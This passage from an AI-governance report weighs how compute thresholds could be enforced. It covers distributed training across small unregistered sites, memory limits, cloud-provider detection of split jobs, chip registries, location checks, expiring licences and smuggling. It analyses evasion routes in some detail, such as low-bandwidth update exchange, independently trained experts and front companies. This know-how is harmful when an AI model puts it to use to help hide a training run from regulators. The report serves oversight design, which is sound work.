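C is the number of operations that the chips perform for training. The factor η (eta) is the share that remains useful after the losses from spreading the work, mainly because separately trained copies of the model drift apart. The factor χ (chi) allows for a model that is too small for the amount of training it receives. Each site has limited memory, so the developer has to keep training a small model long after a larger one would have been a better use of the chips. For the largest run, the calculation is

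2.5 × 10^26 × 0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A conventional developer could train an equally good model in one data centre with only about 8% as much computation, or 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took the same amount. Newer training methods would make the hidden model better than GPT-4, but it would still be far behind models from the largest training runs of 2026.

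Extra spending hardly helps at this scale. In another of Rahman's scenarios, a run with 2,880 sites and $2.3 billion of hardware is equivalent to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Expanding to 4,706 sites costs nearly two-thirds more and raises that figure by about a tenth.

The $3.8 billion figure is less reassuring than it seems, for two reasons. First, Rahman counts 10^26 FLOP after subtracting the losses from spreading the work, whereas California's law counts the operations performed, so a developer could cross the legal threshold for less money, though with an even weaker model. Second, some of the apparent waste is useful, because a small model that has had a lot of training is cheaper to run. Rahman accepts that the calculation penalizes moderate extra training too heavily. But the largest run gives its model about 51 times the most efficient amount of training, well beyond what a developer would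 choose to make the model cheaper to run.

The estimated steep loss of quality is reassuring if a regulator wants to keep hidden projects away from the frontier. But MIRI fears that the danger may begin near 10^24 FLOP, and in that case a model equivalent to twenty times that much compute would be a disaster even if it was trained inefficiently.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Nobody has carried out a run like the larger ones in the table. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real example, did better than Rahman had originally assumed in several respects, and he updated the simulator to match. That is encouraging for the simulator at this scale but is little evidence of its accuracy for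 thousands of sites.

The estimates for the largest scenarios are the least reliable because groups of sites have to share each copy of the model and constantly send compressed data between them. More cautious assumptions about how much this compression harms training can cut the estimated value of a 2,000-site run by about half. The conversion from prediction error to equivalent computing is also uncertain, so the hidden model could be better or worse than the table suggests. According to Rahman, the basic finding that unregistered sites can cross the existing and proposed thresholds is robust.

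Some assumptions favour the developer. Every site finishes its share of the work on time, and the supply of good training text never runs out. The second of these matters a great deal. The model in the 10^26 FLOP scenario has 180 billion parameters, so by the usual formula it would need

2.5 × 10^26 / (6 × 180 billion) ≈ 230 trillion tokens

DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens. The developer would have to repeat its data many times or generate more, and Rahman did not account for the resulting loss of quality. The two-year schedule is also generous, though Rahman reports that the simulated runs would still be well above the thresholds with a six-month limit.

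A newer calculation suggests that the biggest cost estimate could be far too high. Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator with 1 Gbps connections, ten times faster than in Rahman's main scenario. At that speed, the two nearly agree on 10^25 FLOP, for which Parshall gets 15 sites and Rahman 16. For 10^26 FLOP, Parshall gets 298 sites, compared with Rahman's 4,706 at the slower speed. At Rahman's average of about $800,000 per site, 298 sites would cost roughly $240 million instead of $3.8 billion.

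Faster connections may not explain the whole difference, because Parshall also fixed the simulator's search for the best arrangement and applied the penalty for many copies only to the part of the prediction error that more training could remove. Still, businesses can buy 1 Gbps connections, which cost very little compared with the hardware. The $3.8 billion figure is best read as the cost under poor network conditions, and a regulator should not count on it as a deterrent.

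These numbers are for sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents each, not for people with one GPU each. The 34 sites in Rahman's middle scenario hold up to 544 H100-equivalents in total, and the 4,706 sites hold about 75,000. A typical site costs more than most houses. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A group of single-H100 owners would need at least sixteen times as many members as Rahman's developer has sites, and probably many more, because the members would have to split any large model over their home connections. The simulations are strong evidence that a rich organisation could evade a 16-chip threshold, but much weaker evidence that hobbyists could.

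### Adding a memory limit

The original definition measured clusters by speed alone, as President Biden's 2023 order had done. Rahman found that some AI chips have so much memory for their speed that a site could stay under the threshold while holding more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s. The extra memory lets each site hold a larger model, which avoids much of the waste in the previous calculation.

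In April 2026 MIRI responded by adding a limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster now needs registration if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. In June, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book still had the older wording of *Article II*.

Under the new limit, the largest model that fits at an unregistered site falls from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer who wants a better model has to split it between sites and accept the resulting losses. MIRI said in its announcement that the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published the following month, gives the same increase in sites but an extra cost of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

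Five times as many sites would cost only one and a half times as much in total because each site would have fewer chips, so the average site would cost about a third as much as before. The limit therefore raises a secret project's risk of exposure more than its cost. If, as in the earlier example, one person works at each site and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling the authorities, going from 34 sites to 170 raises the chance of a leak from 3% to 16%.

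The benefit is uneven, though. The sites in Rahman's estimates for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already have no more memory than the new limit allows, so those estimates stay the same. Connection speed matters too. Parshall compared sites under the memory limit with sites that had as much memory as they needed, all with 1 Gbps connections:

| Training compute | Sites with unlimited memory | Sites under the memory limit |
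|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 15 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 298 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 33,838 |

With good connections between sites, the memory limit barely affects a training run at the EU's threshold, roughly doubles the number of sites needed at California's, and becomes a huge obstacle beyond that. It affects larger runs more because they need larger models to use the computing efficiently. The limit is therefore most useful against a hidden project that tries to approach the frontier, and least useful for enforcing a ban as low as 10^24 FLOP.

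The limit places little burden on honest owners. Rahman points out that research workstations with four to eight GPUs fall well below the 1,280 GB limit, as does a standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB. Most companies that render films or animations would also be unaffected, because their graphics cards use a type of memory that the limit does not count.

For the same reason, the new limit does nothing about the group in the standard objection. An H100 has a sixteenth of the permitted memory, and a gaming card usually has much less. The members live in separate homes with slow connections, so the only part of the definition that applies to them is the ban on working together. To enforce that ban, an authority would need evidence from outside the home, such as sales records, an informant or the project's public announcements.

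## Cloud providers and customers who split their work

A cloud provider has records of how its chips are used because it installs them, assigns them to customers and bills for every hour. A customer who wants to train a large model unnoticed can still divide the work into several jobs, or spread it over several accounts or companies. To detect the run from the provider's records, someone would have to identify which ones belong together and add them up.

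### What providers already record

Customers have to say in advance how many machines they want, which chips and for how long. These details alone limit how much computing they can do. For example, 10,000 H100s rented for 46 days can perform at most about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

While a job runs, providers also measure the traffic between machines, the data entering and leaving the cluster, and electricity use, which they need to know to look after the equipment. Seferis and Fist add that some providers record how busy each chip is. Providers know the customer's name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses and devices, but they do not collect the customer's code, training data or settings, which are private.

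*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Fist and others, proposes using these records in regulation. Providers would act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. They would secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers say about their work and in some cases enforce the rules themselves. They could report large jobs under code numbers instead of customers' names. If regulators needed to know more about the code or data, future chips might certify particular facts without revealing the rest, though building this into the hardware would take an estimated two to four years.

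### A two-step test

Seferis and Fist turn the proposal into a procedure for finding customers who split their work. The first step looks at each job separately and compares three numbers with fixed thresholds:

- the total operations, C_W
- the speed, C_W / t_W, where t_W is the job's duration
- the bandwidth of the links between machines, B_W

A job counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and the provider dismisses only jobs that are below all three. This will flag a lot of innocent work, which Seferis and Fist accept because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed training run.

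The second step adds up all the suspicious jobs under one customer's identity. It sums jobs that ran one after another, since each may have continued training the same model, and jobs that ran at the same time, but only if those exchanged more than a set amount of data. A final check combines the two. If any sum reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, the provider refers the customer for inspection.

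For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the threshold, so that the second step can include the smaller pieces of a split workload.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s, runs them at half their peak speed and splits a training run of 10^26 FLOP into five jobs at three providers. Each job performs 2 × 10^25 FLOP and takes 46 days. Between jobs, the customer moves the partly trained model to the next provider.

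| Job | Provider | Finished | That provider's total (FLOP) | Total across providers (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | day 46 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | B | day 93 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 3 | A | day 139 | 4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | B | day 185 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 5 | C | day 231 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

Every job is well above 10^24 FLOP, so all five go on to the second step. No provider's own total reaches half the threshold, but a central body with all three providers' records would find that the fifth job brings the combined total to the threshold. It could find this before that job starts, because the method counts jobs that customers have booked but not yet run.

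The published version lists only running or booked jobs as inputs. A customer who booked one job at a time would never have more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP on that list, so providers would also have to count finished jobs.

### Why successive jobs are hard to hide

The speed threshold would catch this customer much earlier. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that anyone who stays below it needs at least three or four years to train a frontier model. With three years, the threshold is

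10^26 FLOP / 9.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s

or about 2,100 H100s at half their peak speed. The customer in the example uses nearly five times as many, so provider A could flag the first job by itself, without any records from B or C.

Splitting the run into more successive jobs would not bring the customer under the speed threshold, because each job would be shorter but no slower. Most training runs take about 100 days. Even over the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for, the customer would need an average of 4,200 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP. Even if a strict pause on AI made a run of 740 days worthwhile, as Rahman estimates, the customer would still exceed the threshold.

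This supports another of the method's assumptions, that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training. Each stage needs a cluster of thousands of chips, and so few companies can rent one out that a regulator can deal with each individually.

Inspecting everyone who used more than 2,100 H100s for a single hour would cause many false alarms. A weather service running a forecast on that many chips would face an inspection, for example. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 could form more than 7,000 clusters of that size, though the biggest companies keep many of those chips for themselves. Seferis and Fist expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford frontier training.

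That is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but less so for lower ones. The same calculation gives about 210 H100s for the EU's threshold and 21 for the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so under the treaty a customer who rented three ordinary servers would need inspecting. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would take the limit from 2,100 H100s to about 230 after two years.

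### Jobs that run at the same time

Parallel jobs are a greater problem because each can use a much smaller cluster. Kryś and colleagues argue that methods such as DiLoCo make this kind of splitting "significantly more feasible than before". Janet Egan, one of the three, also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*.

Seferis and Fist take DiLoCo into account and still expect such runs to be detectable, because even a 500-fold or 1,000-fold reduction in communication leaves a lot of data to exchange. They would set the data threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in ordinary training, then lowering the result by a "few orders of magnitude".

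How many orders of magnitude turns out to matter. Take a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 235,000 training steps. If each site sends a full 32-bit update at every step, it sends

671 billion × 4 bytes × 235,000 ≈ 630,000 terabytes

If it sends a four-bit update every 500 steps, the total is about 158 terabytes, 4,000 times less than the ordinary amount. A threshold a thousand times below the ordinary amount (630 terabytes) would miss the run, but one ten thousand times below (63 terabytes) would catch it. Over 100 days, 158 terabytes averages about 146 megabits per second, roughly what thirty people use to stream high-definition video.

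The volume alone is therefore a poor clue. A better one, suggested by Seferis and Fist, is whether a job that looks like training exchanges data with the outside world while it runs. Training jobs normally have no reason to do this, so a provider can treat one that does as suspicious. This clue is less useful now that large companies train across several sites themselves, as Kryś and colleagues say OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. A provider could ask such well-known customers what they are doing, but it could no longer assume that a legitimate training run stays in one building.

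Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals, which would give providers a pattern to look for. Kryś and colleagues think customers could probably disguise such patterns, though doing so cannot reduce the computing that the training requires.

A third reason for confidence, the small scale of experiments, has weakened since Seferis and Fist wrote. The experiments they cited had used at most four servers with eight H100s each, on models with up to a billion parameters. The Covenant-72B project has since trained a model with 72 billion parameters, though nobody has shown that the approach works at the frontier.

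### The pieces that are too small to count

The first step of the test can miss small jobs. A single server with eight H100s can perform about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 18 months. That is below the threshold for one job, and the server is far too slow to attract attention and has no fast links to other machines. The provider would conclude that the job isn't training, so the second step would never add it to other jobs.

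About 530 such servers could together perform 10^26 FLOP in 18 months if pooling them caused no losses. In practice, each server's small memory and the losses from pooling would leave the customer with a much weaker model than it should have got for the money.

If one customer rents all the servers, the provider can easily close the gap by adding up all the usage on the account. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the customer would owe about $110 million, and the provider would hardly need automated detection to notice a customer that large. The size of the bill would give the provider a reason to investigate, but it would still have to find out whether the customer was training one large model or running thousands of unrelated jobs.

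### When the accounts belong to different people

The method runs separately for each customer identity. If 530 people each rent one server, nobody adds their jobs together, even if they exchange a lot of data.

Seferis and Fist rely on know-your-customer checks here, and these should work fairly well against one developer with many false names. Accounts that share a payment card, a device or an IP address probably have the same owner. But the standard objection to chip limits is about separate people who cooperate, and each of them can pass the strictest identity check. As in banking, a law can treat people who act together as a single actor, but someone must first have a reason to suspect that they are cooperating.

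Providers would have to look for connections between customers instead. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges and which IP addresses it communicates with. They think this might reveal parallel jobs, but that it will be difficult unless providers share what they find, because each company has records of only its own side of the communication.

Such sharing exists only in part. Seferis and Fist consider it technically easy and blame politics for the delay, because the United States, the EU and China would need to agree on a common procedure. They hope that providers might start voluntarily. They also suggest using code numbers to protect customers' privacy. The totals would be correct only if every provider used the same number for the same customer, so some trusted body would have to issue the numbers and know which customer each one identifies.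 In 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up with the risk.

Even with complete sharing, Seferis and Fist admit that they could not detect a model whose parts train almost independently. In some language models, called "mixtures of experts", each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. Researchers have trained such experts separately, then joined them with a short round of fine-tuning. The jobs exchange nothing during the main training, so the second step would not add them together, even if one customer ran them all. EU law would still count all the parts towards one model's total, but the provider's traffic records would contain no sign that the jobs belonged together.

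Nobody knows whether this works for frontier models. The published experiments used much smaller models, and developers of the largest mixture-of-experts models have trained all the parts together. Seferis and Fist note that a hundred small parts would be harder to find than ten large ones, and that regulators might then need chips that can certify what they are computing.

Seferis and Fist's claim that detection is "likely feasible" is convincing for one customer who runs large jobs in succession. For many customers with small jobs, detection depends on cooperation between providers that does not yet exist, and Kryś and colleagues have the stronger case there. Neither group tested detection on real training runs. Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through the ways to evade it, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training.

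### What American law requires of providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks rested on a separate order from 2021. The proposal would not have required reports on American customers, so a group of Americans could have split a training run without being reported.

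Export law has since introduced customer checks. A January rule on selling AI chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) makes checks on remote users a condition of a licence. The company receiving the chips must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised ones. The seller must list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other named places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

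Until a broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, American export controls let a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip rent one in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion that providing cloud computing was not an export, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

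Whoever exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries elsewhere are also covered, because the rule is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

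"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is nearly fifty times the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered. Running at half their peak speed, 760 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in ten months.

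It is unclear whether affiliated customers can each use that much. The ultimate-parent test determines which customers the rule covers, but that doesn't mean the use of all a parent's subsidiaries is added up. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate allowance for each company, while Morrison Foerster writes of computing provided "to or for companies", which suggests one total for all the covered customers at a data centre, related or not. Morrison Foerster also advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, which makes more sense if the threshold applies to the total.

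On the second reading, splitting work among sister companies at one data centre achieves nothing, but spreading it over several data centres might still work. The rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Two sites run by the same company could easily fit that description, but sites run by competitors probably would not, even if customers at the two sites were exchanging model updates over the internet. Ten affiliates with 760 H100s each, at ten unconnected providers, could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same ten months, before any losses from pooling.

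The rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, so it does not limit training by anyone else. A developer from outside those countries can split a training run among any number of foreign data centres without the threshold applying. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on both the size of the threshold and how the rule adds up computing.

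## Tracking chips and finding undeclared ones

Cloud providers keep records of the chips they rent out, but nobody keeps such records for chips that owners run at home. An authority could start counting at the factory. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so officials would supervise a few plants rather than thousands or millions of owners. Whether this helps against many small holders depends on how accurate the count stays after the chips leave the factory, and on what officials can learn from a list of people who each own a legal number of chips.

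### A registry from factory to scrapping

A chip registry is a database with an entry for every AI chip. Rahman describes a version, first proposed for export controls, in which owners must report when they hold, transfer or decommission a chip. In practice it could work like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a serial number and reports it to the registry.
2. Every company or person who receives the chip confirms that they have it, and every seller names the buyer.
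3. The last owner reports scrapping the chip and hands it in or proves its destruction.

Officials can then compare production with what owners can show them:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips accounted for

Suppose factories have made a million chips, owners have scrapped 20,000, and inspectors can account for 965,000. The other 15,000 are missing, and the registry lists the last known holder of each. Officials would still need spot checks, because an owner could claim to still have a chip they had secretly sold.

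A registry that tracks chips from the factory would cover even people who buy a single chip, unless the law exempts them. If 42,000 people each bought one H100, officials would have all their names. Together, those chips could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in four and a half months if they used their faster 8-bit arithmetic and pooling didn't slow them down. Private individuals rarely spend $25,000 on a processor, so a sudden rise in single-chip orders would stand out in a national registry, though perhaps not in any one dealer's accounts.

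The list would not show whether the 42,000 were working together. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* raises a similar problem for one owner with many chips, who might be using them for a single training run or for many small projects. It proposes that anyone with a large number of chips register training runs in advance. People with one chip each would not have to register unless the law also covered joint runs, and even then a group that wanted to stay hidden would not register.

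No government has a complete registry of this kind. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. This is partly because chips are resold so often. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report that Feldgoise co-wrote, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands.

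Chips already sold would be the hardest to register, because a new registry would depend on sellers' old records and on owners coming forward. Evaders may also prefer these chips. Rahman's simulated developer often does best with Nvidia's A100, an older chip that costs about $7,000, exists in large numbers and has a lot of memory for its speed. To match the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, the developer uses 31,250 A100s, with 50 at each of 625 sites, and a registry that covered only new chips would miss all of them.

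If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, chips sold before the registry began will make up an eighth of the total after three years. But their combined speed will fall only as they wear out, so they could still be enough to cross a fixed limit such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

### Plan A's rules for makers, buyers and data centres

Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would also restrict where the chips may be. According to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories and their customers would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and the customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to register and show inspectors that they were secure against cyberattack. Those that trained AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs,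 and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, either country could halt the chips in these data centres at any time.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes two governments moving their chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites" once they were confident that they controlled almost all of them. Each country's auditors could inspect the other's whitesites, and more auditors in the factories would make sure that new chips went there too.

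Allowing AI chips to operate only in licensed buildings would affect people with one chip each more than a registry would. Normally, an inspector who finds a lawful number of chips in a house has to prove that their owner is cooperating with others. Under a licensing rule, the inspector would only have to show that the building is unlicensed. The group of single-chip owners in the standard objection would then be breaking the law from the start, unless it used consumer hardware.

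The plan aims to account for at least 98.5% of each country's chips, but the missing 1.5% is not negligible. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that is about 235,000. These could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at half their peak speed, which is ten times California's threshold. However, someone would have to pool most of them without being found, which is much harder than hiding them one by one.

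Plan A is only a proposal, and the equipment for checking what a data centre is running does not yet exist in usable form. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it will take one or two years to prepare. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Unlike a registry of new chips, the plan would cover old ones, but officials would have to find them before moving them. They should find it fairly easy to locate a warehouse with 10,000 chips and very hard to locate a single chip in a spare room.

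Alexander compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories register, pharmacies are inspected, and each sale goes into a database, yet most people barely notice. The comparison is a good answer to the fear that tracking requires a police state, since most of the work falls on a few large companies. It is less helpful on leaks, because a stolen chip, unlike a stolen pill, can be used for years in one training run after another.

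### Checking location by signal delay

A registry lists where chips should be. Location verification is a way to check. In the method that CSET favours, a trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

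distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip's reply reaches the server five thousandths of a second after the server sends its message, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore but is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 thousandths of a second to answer a server in Singapore, so it would fail the test. Its owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but could not speed one up. For this reason, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the method is harder to fool than satellite positioning, though much less precise.

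That precision can distinguish countries but not neighbouring houses. Two H100s in adjacent flats give much the same result as two in one server. Rahman writes that location checks on enough chips "would preclude distributed training", because officials could track down the sites and would be alerted if many chips went silent. This is plausible for a single developer hiding its sites, but less so for a thousand volunteers whose chips are exactly where the registry lists them. Silence would also be a poor clue when chips are in home computers, because people switch those off. If 5% of 42,000 single-chip owners were offline at any moment, the system would report 2,100 silent chips.

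Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A GPU in Singapore might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but the evidence now weighs against that claim. IAPS found that a software-only version was feasible and fairly cheap. CSET agrees that the cost is feasible, though "non-trivial", and warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

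CSET compared signal delay with physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, satellite positioning, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Only signal delay and physical inspections met its standards for security and accuracy. In all of more than ten million simulated scenarios, signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. CSET therefore proposes using delay checks to generate leads for inspectors to follow up.

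In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia already offers customers Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring their own chips that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

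Owners of existing chips would have to install any new software themselves, and those with something to hide would not do so. Rahman also says that manufacturers cannot add location checks to chips that lack the right firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Many chips already in use would therefore never respond to a location check.

### Licences that expire

A stronger measure would make each chip stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. A smuggled or undeclared chip would then run only until its current licence expired. In one version, offline licensing, the owner loads a new licence file onto the chip, which checks that the file is genuine.

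The licence could also limit the amount of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which small security circuits hold an allowance that shrinks with every calculation. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An allowance for 30 days at half the chip's peak speed would be

5 × 10^14 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

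A group that wanted to perform 10^25 FLOP would use up about 7,700 such allowances. Officials would know how many chips were active, who had renewed them and how much work each had done, but they could not tell a pooled training run from 7,700 separate projects. They could require a signed statement about the work for each renewal, which would at least expose members of a secret group to prosecution for lying.

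Rahman also discusses a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with other chips on an approved list. He says this directly blocks the communication that DiLoCo needs, which seems too strong because DiLoCo's main advantage is that it works over slow connections. By Rahman's figures, small sites can exceed 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic. To stop DiLoCo, the restriction would also have to cover ordinary internet traffic, which many lawful uses of a chip depend on.

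These licences do not exist on current chips. An H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner with access to the firmware could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began in 2027 would be ready between mid-2032 and 2035. Until then, chips without the circuits would become more valuable to evaders, and no authority could switch those chips off.

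### A limit per buyer, and how smugglers would get round it

The United States has come closest to limiting the number of AI chips per buyer with an exemption for small orders in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule capped exports of AI chips to most countries, but a buyer could still receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's cap. That is about 1,700 H100s, at 15,800 units each. Buyers headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo did not qualify.

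The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody knows how the exemption would have worked. The chips in one year's allowance could have performed 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months at half their peak 16-bit speed. A buyer could have obtained more by ordering through several front companies, and there is plenty of evidence that smugglers know how to use them.

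Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from the more than ten schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered. AI Frontiers, citing Bloomberg, reports that over 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which argues for tracking chips, cites a smuggling ring that sold $2.5 billion worth of them.

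*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

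The table shows how many buyers a smuggler would need under different yearly limits. It treats every chip as one H100 and assumes that half of the 450,000 chips arrived in each year.

| Yearly limit per buyer | Buyers needed for 8,000 chips | Buyers needed for 225,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 chips (Diffusion Rule exemption) | 5 | 133 |
| 16 chips | 500 | 14,000 |
| 1 chip | 8,000 | 225,000 |

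Someone with $300 million could easily set up five front companies. The chips in the Indian case averaged about $37,500 each, so a full order of 1,700 would have cost about $64 million. If setting up each front company cost $5,000 (an invented figure), that would add less than 0.01% to the cost of an order that size, but 13% to the cost of an order for one chip. At low limits, the bigger obstacle is finding thousands of people to sign for the chips who will all keep quiet.

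The known cases all involve wholesale smuggling by organised businesses, rather than thousands of people who each bought a chip and kept it. This may be partly because large schemes are easier to discover, but smugglers have also had no reason to work in such small lots, since a single company could order thousands of chips at once. The cases show that a generous limit per buyer would fail against a determined organisation, but they are weak evidence about independent volunteers, who could obey any limit per buyer and still pool their chips.

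### American sales conditions and bills in 2026

In January 2026 the United States began allowing some sales of the H200, an AI chip more advanced than the H100, to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect these sales to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. The conditions on the sales include the checks on remote users described in the previous section.

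Alexander lists several more conditions. Chipmakers must identify their customers, prove that those customers identify their own, and vouch for the physical security of the places where the chips will go. They must certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the American government. An independent laboratory must also confirm that the chips are no faster than the chipmaker reports. None of the conditions on his list limits how many chips one buyer may have. They also apply to exports, so they would not affect Americans pooling their own chips.

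The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would add location checks for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Commerce could choose signal-delay checks or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

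The annual US defence bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require licences for remote access to them. A former White House official told the reporters that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A senior House Republican published the bill's text on 8 December, and the House had not yet voted on it when the article was published.

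If it becomes law, the tracking requirement will be a step towards a registry, and the equipment built for it could later help enforce other rules. But its purpose is to keep chips out of China, so a hundred Americans who train a model together on chips they bought in the United States would not break it.

### Rewards for informants

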